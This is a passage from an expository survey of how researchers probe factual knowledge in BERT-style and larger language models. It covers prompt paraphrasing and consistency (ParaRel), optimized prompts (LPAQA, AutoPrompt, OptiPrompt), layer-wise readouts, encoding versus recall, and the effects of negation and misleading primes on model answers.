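The sorting is imperfect. Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that all the filters missed. GPT-2 XL assigns Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy and Roch Chagnon to anthropology, apparently because a real philosopher and a real anthropologist have those surnames. The answers that passed as recall include Singapore for the citizenship of Thomas Ong, and Ong is a common surname there.

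Saynova and colleagues left masked language models to future work. Their tests should transfer with little change, since they need only prompts and answers, and the filters were first developed to study BERT. Invented subjects are especially useful because they show how confident and consistent a model can be when it has no fact to draw on. The map of the network's interior is less likely to transfer. In a left-to-right model, the subject's vectors cannot depend on later words, so at the end of "Astrid Lindgren" the network has processed the name but not yet the question. In BERT, every position draws on the whole sentence from the first layer, so the last token of the subject has no such special role.

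## Rewording the question and training the prompt

BERT-large correctly completes "Adriaan Pauw was born in [MASK]" with Amsterdam. But it completes "Adriaan Pauw is native to [MASK]" with Madagascar, and "Adriaan Pauw is a [MASK]-born person" with Luxembourg. Someone who tried only the second wording would conclude that the network hasn't learned where Pauw, a Dutch statesman, was born.

A wrong answer can mean that the network never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact and the prompt failed to bring it out. A missing fact requires more training or a passage that contains it, while a stored fact requires only a better question. Petroni and colleagues called LAMA's scores a lower bound because a prompt can miss facts that the network has stored. But a single correct answer doesn't show that the network stored Pauw's birthplace either, since a Dutch-looking name followed by "was born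 in" might be enough to produce Amsterdam.

### Asking for the same fact in several ways

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel to find out how often the wording changes the answer. It contains 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They began with Petroni's template for each relation and added correct paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection, wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, and some of their own. Two more experts then corrected the list. Graduate students who were shown pairs of filled-in templates accepted 95.5% of them as paraphrases. The standard is fairly loose, however. "Is native to" is more common for plants and animals than for statesmen, which may explain the Madagascar answer.

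For each relation, the model has to choose from the objects that occur in the data for that relation. This makes the task easier than LAMA's, because the model can't answer with a word such as "tv" when the answer should be a television network.

Consistency is the share of template pairs that give the same answer. A relation with $n$ templates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $D$ is the set of subjects and $\hat{o}_k(d)$ is the model's answer for subject $d$ under template $k$, then

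$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{o}_k(d) = \hat{o}_l(d)\right]$$

where the last term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The answers need not be correct. Elazar and colleagues compute the measure only for the 31 relations in which each subject has a single correct object, since two different answers can otherwise both be true.

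Four of their examples from BERT-large, with three templates each, illustrate the calculation:

| Subject and question | Answers under three templates | Correct answer | Matching pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wales, capital | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger, developer | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Yahoo | 3 of 3 |
| Nissan Livina Geniss, manufacturer | Nissan, Renault, Renault | Nissan | 1 of 3 |
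| Adriaan Pauw, birthplace | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Amsterdam | 0 of 3 |

If these were four subjects of one relation, the relation's consistency would be 7 out of 12, or 58%. Accuracy under the first template would be 75%. Accuracy would fall to 25% if a subject had to be right under all three templates, because only Wales is.

The full results, in per cent, show the same spread:

| Model | Right under LAMA's template | Consistency | Right under every template | Right under at least one |
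| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |

Consistency can be as low as 61% even when most templates agree, because one deviating template creates several mismatched pairs. With nine templates, close to ParaRel's average, there are 36 pairs. If seven templates give one answer and the other two share a different one, 21 pairs match in the larger group and one in the smaller, which makes 22 out of 36, or 61%. The 61% is also an average, and consistency varies widely between relations. BERT-large reaches 92% on which country a city is the capital of, and 44% on who owns something.

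Even when two templates use the same words and the same grammatical link between subject and object, and so differ only in things like tense or word order, BERT-large gives different answers for about one pair in five.

Consistency and accuracy are correlated across relations, at 0.67 for RoBERTa-base and 0.82 for BERT-large. BERT-large is also more consistent on facts it gets right with at least one template (65.2%) than on facts it gets wrong with every template (48.1%). We would expect this if rewording changes a model's answer less often when it has stored the fact than when it is guessing. But 48.1% is still high for answers that are all wrong, and the majority baseline is perfectly consistent even though it ignores the subject. Agreement between wordings has some use as a confidence score, but it can also come from a preference for one answer that several templates share, as probably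 happens with "Microsoft" for software.

BERT-large answers 65.7% of the questions correctly under at least one template and 29.5% under all of them. For the 36% in between, the outcome depends on the wording. These may include facts that the network stored but LAMA's question failed to retrieve. They will also include lucky guesses, since nine templates biased towards different answers provide nine chances to hit the right one. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not store much of T-REx, because none of the templates retrieved the remaining third of the facts. That is reasonable, though a tenth template might have retrieved some of them.

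The team also tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. They gave BERT-base the templates of three relations and penalized differences between its answer distributions for the same subject, while continuing to train it to fill in masks. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right under every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. More than half of the second gain remained when they left out the penalty and trained only on the templates. When they kept the penalty and left out the mask-filling, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, since a network can become more consistent by making its answers depend less on the question.

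### Searching for a better prompt

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for the best wordings in ordinary English. For each relation, they gathered about a thousand facts from Wikidata that are not in LAMA and used them to generate and rank templates. They mined Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, then kept the words that link them. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" yields "capital of [S] is [O]". They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. The resulting collection is known as LPAQA.

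One of their examples concerns DirectX, Microsoft's software for games and graphics:

| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "DirectX is developed by [MASK]" | 11.0% | 34.6% |
| "DirectX is created by [MASK]" | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| "[MASK] released the DirectX" | 17.0% | not in the top five |

Changing "is developed by" to "is created by" corrects the model's answer from Intel to Microsoft, mainly because Intel's probability falls by more than two-thirds. Microsoft's probability hardly changes, so the new wording does little to bring out a fact that the old one missed. The mined template does raise Microsoft's probability, although the next two answers are "They" and "It".

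The best single template for each relation raised P@1 on T-REx from 31.1 to 34.1 for BERT-base and from 32.3 to 39.4 for BERT-large. Weighted combinations of many templates reached 39.6 and 43.9. Counting a fact as known if the model answers correctly with any template in the collection gives 52.6 and 56.1, but this counts every lucky guess as a known fact, as does the corresponding figure for ParaRel.

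Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter score, in which every distinct answer within a relation counts equally, however many questions it answers. Always giving the same answer scores only 2.2 on this measure. BERT-base scores 22.8 whether it uses the hand-written templates or the single templates that had raised its ordinary score by three points. So the single templates helped with common answers but did not, on balance, widen the range of answers BERT-base could give. The weighted combinations raise the stricter score by 3.8 points for BERT-base and 5.0 for BERT-large, less than half of their gains on the ordinary score.

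Jiang's team briefly tried using gradients to search for prompts and abandoned the idea, partly because the results were often unnatural English. A gradient measures how a small change in a network's input would change its output, and here it can indicate which words would make the right answer more probable. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, accepted the unnatural English. Their prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and a final [MASK]. Each trigger starts out as [MASK], and the program then improves them one at a time. For every token $w$ in the vocabulary, it estimates the benefit of putting $w$ in the chosen position as

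$$\mathbf{e}(w) \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $\mathbf{e}(w)$ is BERT's input vector for $w$ and the gradient is taken with respect to the input vector now in that position. The estimate is cheap but rough, so the program runs the model on the most promising tokens and keeps the best. After many rounds over the training facts, the result for the position an athlete plays is "[S] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]". With seven triggers, BERT-base scored 43.3 on T-REx, twelve points above the hand-written templates.

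Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens at all. Since BERT's input is a list of vectors, one can supply vectors that match no word in the vocabulary. Their method, OptiPrompt, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the prompt's vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_m$. By gradient descent, it minimizes the average of

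$$-\log p(o \mid s, \mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_m)$$

over the training facts for a relation, where $s$ is a fact's subject and $o$ its correct object. The most successful version starts from a hand-written template. For citizenship, it starts with BERT's vectors for "is" and "citizen" and moves them wherever the training facts lead.

Zhong and colleagues compared the prompts on BERT-base, with these results for P@1:

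| Prompt | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All 41 relations | LAMA-UHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA, best single template | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt, five triggers | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

The trained prompts score higher even on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from the subject's name. They do worse only on the two one-to-one relations, both about capitals, where the plain English template does best. Giving the same answer for every subject is useless on these relations, which suggests that some of the gains on other relations come from doing that.

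### What a prompt learns from its training facts

Training facts can help predict LAMA's answers even when they don't overlap with the test. Before 2021, researchers assumed that a prompt couldn't pick up answers from such facts. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, shouldn't help with John Donne's birthplace. Zhong and colleagues tested this by predicting the answers from the training facts without a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3. A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each answer occurs with each word of a subject's name, scored 24.6. It scored 62.0 on questions about manufacturers, because it had learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scored 59.6 on questions about what an organization belongs to, apparently by answering FIFA whenever the name contained "football".

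They then trained prompts on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network holds no facts, so any correct answers must come from training the prompt. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 19.9 with this network and 50.8 with the real BERT-base. Almost all of the 19.9 came from prompts that produced a relation's most common answer. For example, French is correct for 60% of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica is correct for 72% of those about continents.

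AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but it could still be learning common answers from its training data. It can only choose real tokens, and these have no meaning in a random network, so it has few ways to change the output. In the pretrained BERT-base, it found prompts for six relations that give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for positions held, "[S] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", produces "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. Shin and colleagues had barred proper nouns and known answers from the trigger tokens to prevent this, but noted that the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

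Readable prompts can also lead a model to give one answer too often. With the hand-written template "[S] has the position of [O]", BERT-base answers "bishop" 9.5% of the time. LPAQA's version adds "a" before the blank, and the share rises to 50.9%, although "bishop" is correct for only 27.3% of the questions.

It would be wrong to subtract 19.9 from 50.8 and call the rest knowledge, because the real BERT may have stored many of the facts that a random network can guess. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA's questions into two groups. A question counts as easy if the naive Bayes classifier gets it right, or if a BERT network with random weights or random input vectors does after training on the same facts. All other questions count as hard. The table gives P@1 for BERT-base:

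| Prompt | Easy (10,546 questions) | Hard (23,493 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

On the hard questions, LPAQA and AutoPrompt gain very little over the hand-written templates. AutoPrompt's lead falls from 11 points overall to 2.4 points. OptiPrompt still leads by 8.7 points, half of its overall lead. This is the best evidence in this line of work that LAMA's templates miss facts that BERT has stored.

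Questions about athletes' positions are an extreme case. AutoPrompt raises the score from 0.5 to 41.7, but it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong because it has learned to answer "midfielder". Jiang and colleagues had reported a 23-point gain on this relation from changing "plays in [O] position" to "plays at [O] position", as an example of how sensitive BERT is to one word. Nearly all of that gain is also on the easy questions.

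OptiPrompt's lead on the hard questions varies widely by relation. Religion, continent and citizenship together account for nearly two-fifths of it, and the hand-written templates for all three score 3% or less on those questions. The template for continents is "[S] is located in [O]", and BERT-base completes it for Snowdon with "Wales", which is true, but the accepted answer is "Europe". For such relations, a trained prompt mostly clarifies what kind of answer is expected. The network's answers then show that it already held some usable information about the subject, so these are cases of unreached facts. On birthplaces and capitals, where the hand-written template is already clear, OptiPrompt gains nothing on the hard questions, so a clear question in plain English seems to get about as much out of BERT there as an optimized one.

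Even the answers to some hard questions may be guessable. Zhong and colleagues point out that failing to predict a fact from the training data with three simple methods doesn't prove that no method could. When the question is where the Norwegian prime minister Francis Hagerup worked, AutoPrompt gives Copenhagen and OptiPrompt gives Oslo, the accepted answer. OptiPrompt may have retrieved a stored fact about Hagerup, or it may have made a better guess about where someone with a Scandinavian name would work.

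### When the wording decides which model is best

Petroni and colleagues assumed that a model which ranks the right answers higher holds more factual knowledge. That assumption is risky if each model does best with different wordings. In their 2022 paper on prompts as probes, Cao and colleagues tested it with at least five equivalent templates for each of 32 relations. On the languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored 3.9 with the worst template and 65.4 with the best. Averaged over relations, the results were:

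| Model | Worst template | LAMA's template | Best template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 23.5 | 39.1 | 46.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.6 | 32.3 | 41.4 |
| GPT2-xl | 11.2 | 24.2 | 33.5 |
| BART-large | 16.2 | 27.7 | 38.9 |

(BART-large was trained to restore damaged text.) The range of each model's scores across templates is wider than most of the gaps between models. RoBERTa-large with its best templates scores higher than BERT-large with LAMA's templates. On the relation "owned by", three different models scored highest and three different models scored lowest across four templates. The ranking of the four models changed with the template on 31 of the 32 relations.

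As a remedy, the team proposed averaging each model's score over several templates and several names for each subject. To test this, they drew 1,000 random sets of 20 relations and ranked eight models on each. The most common ranking of all eight models appeared in 5.5% of the draws when they picked a template and a name at random each time, 25.5% when they used LAMA's own templates and names, and 68.5% when they averaged.

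Averaging across templates makes the comparison more repeatable, but it doesn't bring the score closer to what a model has stored, because a template that fails to convey the question lowers the average even if the model has stored the fact. The average is a good measure of how well a model answers questions as people might phrase them. The best single template would be more suitable for estimating stored facts, provided that one chooses it using other facts and checks that it doesn't simply produce a popular answer.

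The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is more robust than these results might suggest. BERT-large leads whether the templates are the worst, LAMA's or the best, and it also leads on average in ParaRel. It held the same rank in all 1,000 draws, both with LAMA's templates and with averaging.

### Facts that the last layer loses

All of these experiments change the input and read the answer from BERT's last layer. The wording also strongly affects the vectors inside the network. Elazar and colleagues plotted BERT-large's final vectors at the masked position for questions about capitals, and they mostly clustered by template rather than by country. Yet BERT-large's answers about capitals are highly consistent across templates, so the part of the vector that determines the answer must be small compared with the part that reflects the wording.

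Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, asked whether earlier layers contain facts that the last one does not. BERT's output layer works only on the last layer's vectors, so they trained a separate copy of it for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, using masked Wikipedia text and leaving BERT itself unchanged. They then tested every layer on LAMA's questions.

Layer 10 correctly completes "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]" with Philadelphia, but by layer 12 Philadelphia has fallen to rank 26. Of the T-REx facts that BERT-base got right at some layer, it got about 18% wrong at the last layer. For the other parts of LAMA, the share was about a third. This is the most direct sign of facts that BERT stores but fails to output, because the prompt stays the same and only the layer from which the answer is read changes.

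The amount is probably an overestimate, though. A fact counts if any of 12 layers ranks it first, so a guess has 12 chances to succeed, much as it has nine in ParaRel. Each new output layer also has about 24 million adjustable parameters and may be biased towards certain answers. The last layer is still the most accurate for most relations. Accuracy rises with depth, steeply after layer 8, and only about 7% of the T-REx relations score best at an earlier layer.

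The pattern is stronger in models adapted to another task. After training on one version of the SQuAD reading-comprehension questions, BERT-base scored best at an earlier layer for 43% of the relations. Wallat and colleagues found that the loss occurs mostly in the last layers, which such training changes most. A fact that seems to be lost from an adapted model may therefore still be readable a few layers earlier.

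### Stored and recalled facts in large generative models

Research on much larger models has returned to the distinction between facts a model never stored and facts it stored but the prompt didn't retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 generative models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. Its figures don't apply to BERT-style models, which it didn't test, but its design separates the two cases more carefully than the older experiments did.

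They tested whether models had stored and could recall 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, which they call encoding, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, about a hundred words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. Success on either task counts, and they chose facts whose answers the text doesn't give away. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ask for the answer in the same direction as the text, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two reverse it and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model must get all four right, which means that for each question, more than half of its gradable answers over eight attempts are correct.

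Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded and couldn't recall fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while the share that it had encoded but couldn't recall grew.

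The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Reversed questions were also harder, but not when the models chose from a list of options, so the models had the connection in some form. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the stronger models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Since the questions need no chain of inference, Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps the models find facts they already hold.

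Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, which require one success out of two for encoding and four out of four for recall. A model that is slightly unreliable on every question would therefore count as encoding a fact but not recalling it. This can't explain why the gap is much larger for rare facts unless models are also less reliable on those, which is close to what the team claims.

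Wording had no significant effect in any of the 104 statistical comparisons, in sharp contrast to BERT. However, these tests compared the overall scores of two phrasings, which can be equal even when the phrasings fail on different facts. ParaRel's pairwise measure would detect this difference. Wording still matters for newer models outside factual recall. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers five models and 120 tasks, and reports that changing specific features of a prompt's language can bring significant gains.

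A similar test of encoding for BERT would have to cut the passage off right after the mask, because BERT also uses the text that follows it. The rest of a Wikipedia paragraph often reveals the answer, as in the implicit leakage that Cao and colleagues found in 2021. To separate stored facts from good guesses, the test would also have to compare BERT's answers with those it gives for invented subjects in the same passage.

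## Negation, misleading words and supplied passages

BERT-large completes "Birds can [MASK]" with "fly" at 61% probability, and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with the same word at 74%. Unlike paraphrasing, adding "not" reverses the meaning, so the answer should change. Kassner and Schütze (2019) used pairs like this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* to test how much the other words in a question affect the answer.

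### Adding "not" to the question

Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or a similar word by hand into LAMA's templates and its rewritten SQuAD questions. From ConceptNet they took only 2,996 sentences that were easy to negate, which made 42,867 pairs in all. For each pair they checked whether the top answer stayed the same. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the two full lists of answers. It is 100% for identical orders and zero for unrelated ones. These are the results for BERT-large:

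| Source | Same top answer (%) | Rank correlation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 22.7 | 47.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 45.0 | 84.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 54.2 | 88.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplace | 20.1 | 88.3 |
| Google-RE, birth date | 0.3 | 56.8 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 13.2 | 87.0 |
| ConceptNet | 31.3 | 88.6 |
| SQuAD | 41.9 | 86.5 |

The correlation near 90% between word rankings with and without "not" might be high only because the same unlikely words are at the bottom of both. After a reviewer raised this objection, Kassner and Schütze compared rankings for questions with the same template but different subjects and answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. Those correlations were mostly lower, with exceptions for one-to-one relations and birth dates. So changing the subject usually changes the ranking more than adding "not" does.

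The overlap in top answers is harder to interpret, because repeating an answer is only a mistake if the answer was right to begin with. BERT-large wrongly names IBM as the developer of the JDK, but "JDK is not developed by IBM" is true. A better measure is how often a model gives the accepted answer to the negated question, where it is always wrong. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, report this error rate for four models. On T-REx it is close to the models' ordinary scores:

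| Accepted answer ranked first (%) | Ordinary question | Negated question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| BERT-large | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.5 | 14.3 |

A model that took "not" into account would score near zero in the last column. "Not" has more effect on some questions, such as those in Google-RE, where BERT-large's rate drops from 9.8% to 2.0%. After "The capital of [S] is not", the model's top answers include "known" and "listed", which are sensible continuations because people rarely write that a city isn't a capital.

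In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) compared BERT's probabilities for a true and a false ending instead of relying on its top answer. Of the 136 negation items in the published version of the test, 72 are simple sentences built from a 1983 psychology experiment, such as "A robin is a bird", "A robin is a tree" and the same two with "not". BERT usually gave the true ending the higher probability in the affirmative sentences, but never in the negative ones. For "A robin is not a [MASK]", BERT-large's top two answers are "robin" and "bird".

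People initially showed a similar pattern in the 1983 experiment. A brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word reflects how unexpected the word is, and this response indicated that "bird" was the better fit after "A robin is not a". With time to think, people can take the "not" into account.

The other 64 items come from 16 sentence patterns, half of them chosen to be things people might really say. BERT-large preferred the true ending in all eight of the natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very [MASK]", but in none of the eight less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very [MASK]". Ettinger suspects that BERT had seen more statements like the natural ones in training. Eight sentences are too few to confirm this, but they show that "not" sometimes has the right effect.

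### Putting a wrong word in front

Kassner and Schütze's second test puts a wrong word and a question mark before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". They call the word a misprime, after priming experiments in psychology, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so P@1 starts at 100. The table shows how many points it lost with each type of misprime, using "Munich is located in [MASK]" as the example:

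| Text before the question | How they chose the word | T-REx, one-to-one | T-REx, many-to-one | T-REx, many-to-many | Google-RE, birthplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dinosaurs?" | At random | 12.7 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 11.7 |
| "Somalia?" | Correct for another subject | 20.6 | 48.3 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| "Prussia?" | Ranked high by BERT-large for this question | 30.1 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| "Prussia?" and 20 neutral sentences | As above | 28.1 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 98.4 |

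Even a random word before the question eliminates about a fifth of the correct answers on T-REx, so the odd beginning alone causes some of the loss. A word of the right type eliminates many more, and a wrong answer that BERT-large already ranked high eliminates the most. Putting twenty sentences such as "Good to know." between the misprime and the question reduces the loss by roughly a quarter to a third on the two large groups of T-REx relations. It hardly helps with birthplaces, where a single misleading city eliminates nearly all of the 386 correct answers.

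One might suspect that these were near-ties, like Rome and Florence for Conti, which any small push would reverse. Kassner and Schütze partly guarded against this by requiring the misprime's original probability to be at least 30% lower than the correct answer's. The push is also far from small, as three of their examples show (with log-probabilities converted to percentages):

| Question | Original | With "not" | With a misprime |
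| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of … | Moscow 30%, Kiev 20% | Moscow 30%, Kiev 22% | "Kiev?": Kiev about 100%, Moscow 0.2% |
| Platonism is named after … | Plato 22%, Aristotle 3% | Plato 79%, Aristotle 8% | "Cicero?": Cicero 10%, Plato 3% |
| Lexus is owned by … | Toyota 25%, Renault 14% | Ferrari 37%, Fiat 25% | "Microsoft?": Microsoft 30%, Google 12% |

In the question about Alexine, adding "not" leaves the probability of "Moscow" unchanged, while adding the misleading word "Kiev" divides it by more than a hundred. In the question about Platonism, adding "not" makes the correct name more probable. Adding "not" has the intended effect in some questions, such as the one about Lexus, where "Toyota" drops out of the top three predictions.

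The misprimes are artificial, and a one-word question before a statement suggests that the word is the answer. But Kassner and Schütze also give a more natural example. When a sentence introduces Tancred as regent of Antioch and then leaves a blank for the city he helped to conquer, BERT fills in Antioch instead of Jerusalem.

### Filling the gap by association

These results suggest that BERT fills the gap mainly with words associated with the content words around it. "Plato" is associated with "Platonism" whether or not the sentence contains "not", and "Kiev" is associated with a question about birthplaces that has just mentioned Kiev. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that masked language models also give similar answers for opposite relations.

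BERT's training objective helps explain this. BERT was trained to predict which word an author had written, and authors mostly deny things that a reader might otherwise believe. A text is more likely to mention that some birds cannot fly than that they cannot breastfeed, so "fly" may be a good prediction after "Birds cannot", even though it is false of birds in general. Likewise, a word that has just appeared in a passage is likely to appear again, so repeating a recent word, as BERT does with a misprime, is often the correct prediction in ordinary text.

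Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. To test this, they trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. The adjectives formed pairs of opposites, so a subject that "is good" also "is not bad". BERT learned about 90% of the sentences it saw but got only about 20% of the new ones right, although these followed from the sentences it had seen. Equal numbers were therefore not enough, at least in such a small language. When they trained the same network to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly, so it could learn negation but had not done so by predicting hidden words.

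BERT's predictions depend on word order and some small words as well as on content words. It adjusts well to some small words. For example, after "A hammer is not an", nearly all of its top answers begin with a vowel. In another of Ettinger's tests, with 34 two-sentence stories, BERT-large predicted the expected last word 35% of the time, but only 17% of the time after Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence. Its wrong answers usually fit the second sentence but not what the reader must infer from the first. In a story about a car stuck behind deep snow, it predicts that a father hands his son a "note", a "letter" or a "gun" rather than a shovel.

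### Whether the negated questions are fair

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that sentences like "Birds cannot fly" are a poor test of negation. People read the sentence as if it came from a biology lesson, where it is false, but someone looking at an ostrich might say the same words and be right. A model that receives only the sentence has no information about which situation applies. Negated prompts also have far more acceptable answers than affirmative ones. "Birds cannot [MASK]" has thousands of true completions, with no particular reason to prefer any of them.

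Their alternative describes the situation in the prompt. One sentence introduces Jessica, a printer who doesn't like to draw, and the next leaves a blank for what she does like to do. Any answer but "draw" is acceptable, and the model needs no knowledge of the world to rule "draw" out. They chose the verb separately for each model and each person, so that it was often one the model was already likely to predict. A version of RoBERTa-large with further training on Wikipedia sentences repeated the verb about 8% of the time when the first sentence ruled it out, and 52% of the time when it didn't. All the models they report in detail, except DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), were less likely to repeat a verb that the text had ruled out.

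However, their positive and negative texts differ in more than the negation. The positive ones say that Jessica "tries to" do something "as often as possible", and many add "really", which encourages repetition. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, therefore built pairs that differ in a single change. They began with texts of the form "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]", and kept only those for which the model repeats the verb. Then they measured how often each change stops it from doing so:

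| Change (% of answers that no longer repeat the verb) | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "isn't happy to" (verb ruled out) | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "doesn't like to" (verb ruled out) | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both of these (verb fits again) | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very happy to" (verb still fits) | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

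The last row is the control. "Isn't" changes BERT-large's answer barely more often than "very" does, and it changes BERT-base's answer much less often than "very" does. Gubelmann and Handschuh's defence therefore fails for both sizes of BERT. It has some merit for RoBERTa-large, which responds to negation far more than to "very", but RoBERTa-large still gives the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of cases.

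Yet RoBERTa-large also gives the accepted answer to negated LAMA questions almost as often as to ordinary ones. So a model can process "not" in a short text and still fail to apply it to a fact. Gubelmann and Handschuh would attribute this failure to the missing context. Kletz and colleagues mention another possibility, that the stored fact outweighs the negation. Neither experiment separates the two explanations.

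### Training models to respond to "not"

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to correct the problem with further training. A program negated sentences from Wikipedia, and BERT-base received each original together with its negated version, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational [MASK]." The training penalized the network for predicting the original word $x_u$:

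$$L = -\log\bigl(1 - p(x_u \mid \text{both sentences})\bigr)$$

This penalty is near zero when the word is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches one. The first sentence is included because most Wikipedia sentences are not general truths, so without it the network would have no basis for rejecting the word. In other examples, the second sentence repeated the first without adding "not", and the training preserved BERT's original predictions. The team called the resulting model BERTNOT.

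Rezaei and Blanco took a different approach in 2025. They changed the task in which BERT decides whether one sentence follows another. In half of their examples, the second sentence was the true continuation with a "not" added or removed, and the model had to reject it. "The computer screen stayed blank", for instance, doesn't go with "It displayed some images". The table shows how often each model gave the accepted answer to a negated question, before and after training:

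| Error rate on negated questions (%) | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD | Google-RE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base → BERTNOT | 21.4 → 11.9 | 2.2 → 0.7 | 8.6 → 2.1 | 3.8 → 1.1 |
| BERT-base, Rezaei and Blanco | 22.3 → 2.4 | 3.2 → 1.5 | 13.2 → 5.3 | 3.5 → 0.6 |
| BERT-large, Rezaei and Blanco | 24.9 → 5.7 | 4.1 → 2.3 | 15.8 → 7.6 | 2.0 → 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, Rezaei and Blanco | 14.3 → 0.4 | 4.6 → 1.9 | 13.5 → 5.9 | 1.0 → 0.0 |

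In all of these cases, scores on ordinary LAMA questions changed by no more than about a point and a half. However, Hosseini's method did not carry over to BERT-large, whose error rate on T-REx rose from 23.0% to 23.5%. Training with larger steps lowered the error rate to 20.9% but also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions.

A model can have a low error rate on negated questions without understanding them, because any word other than the accepted answer counts as a success. BERTNOT completes "Charles Nodier did not die in [MASK]" with "vain", which is good English but unrelated to where he died. Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach zero errors by answering at random whenever a question contains a negation. When they trained RoBERTa-large on the altered task together with a second one (predicting whether the next sentence contains a negation), its error rate on negated T-REx questions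 fell to 0.8%, but its score on ordinary T-REx questions also fell, from 15.5 to 3.7.

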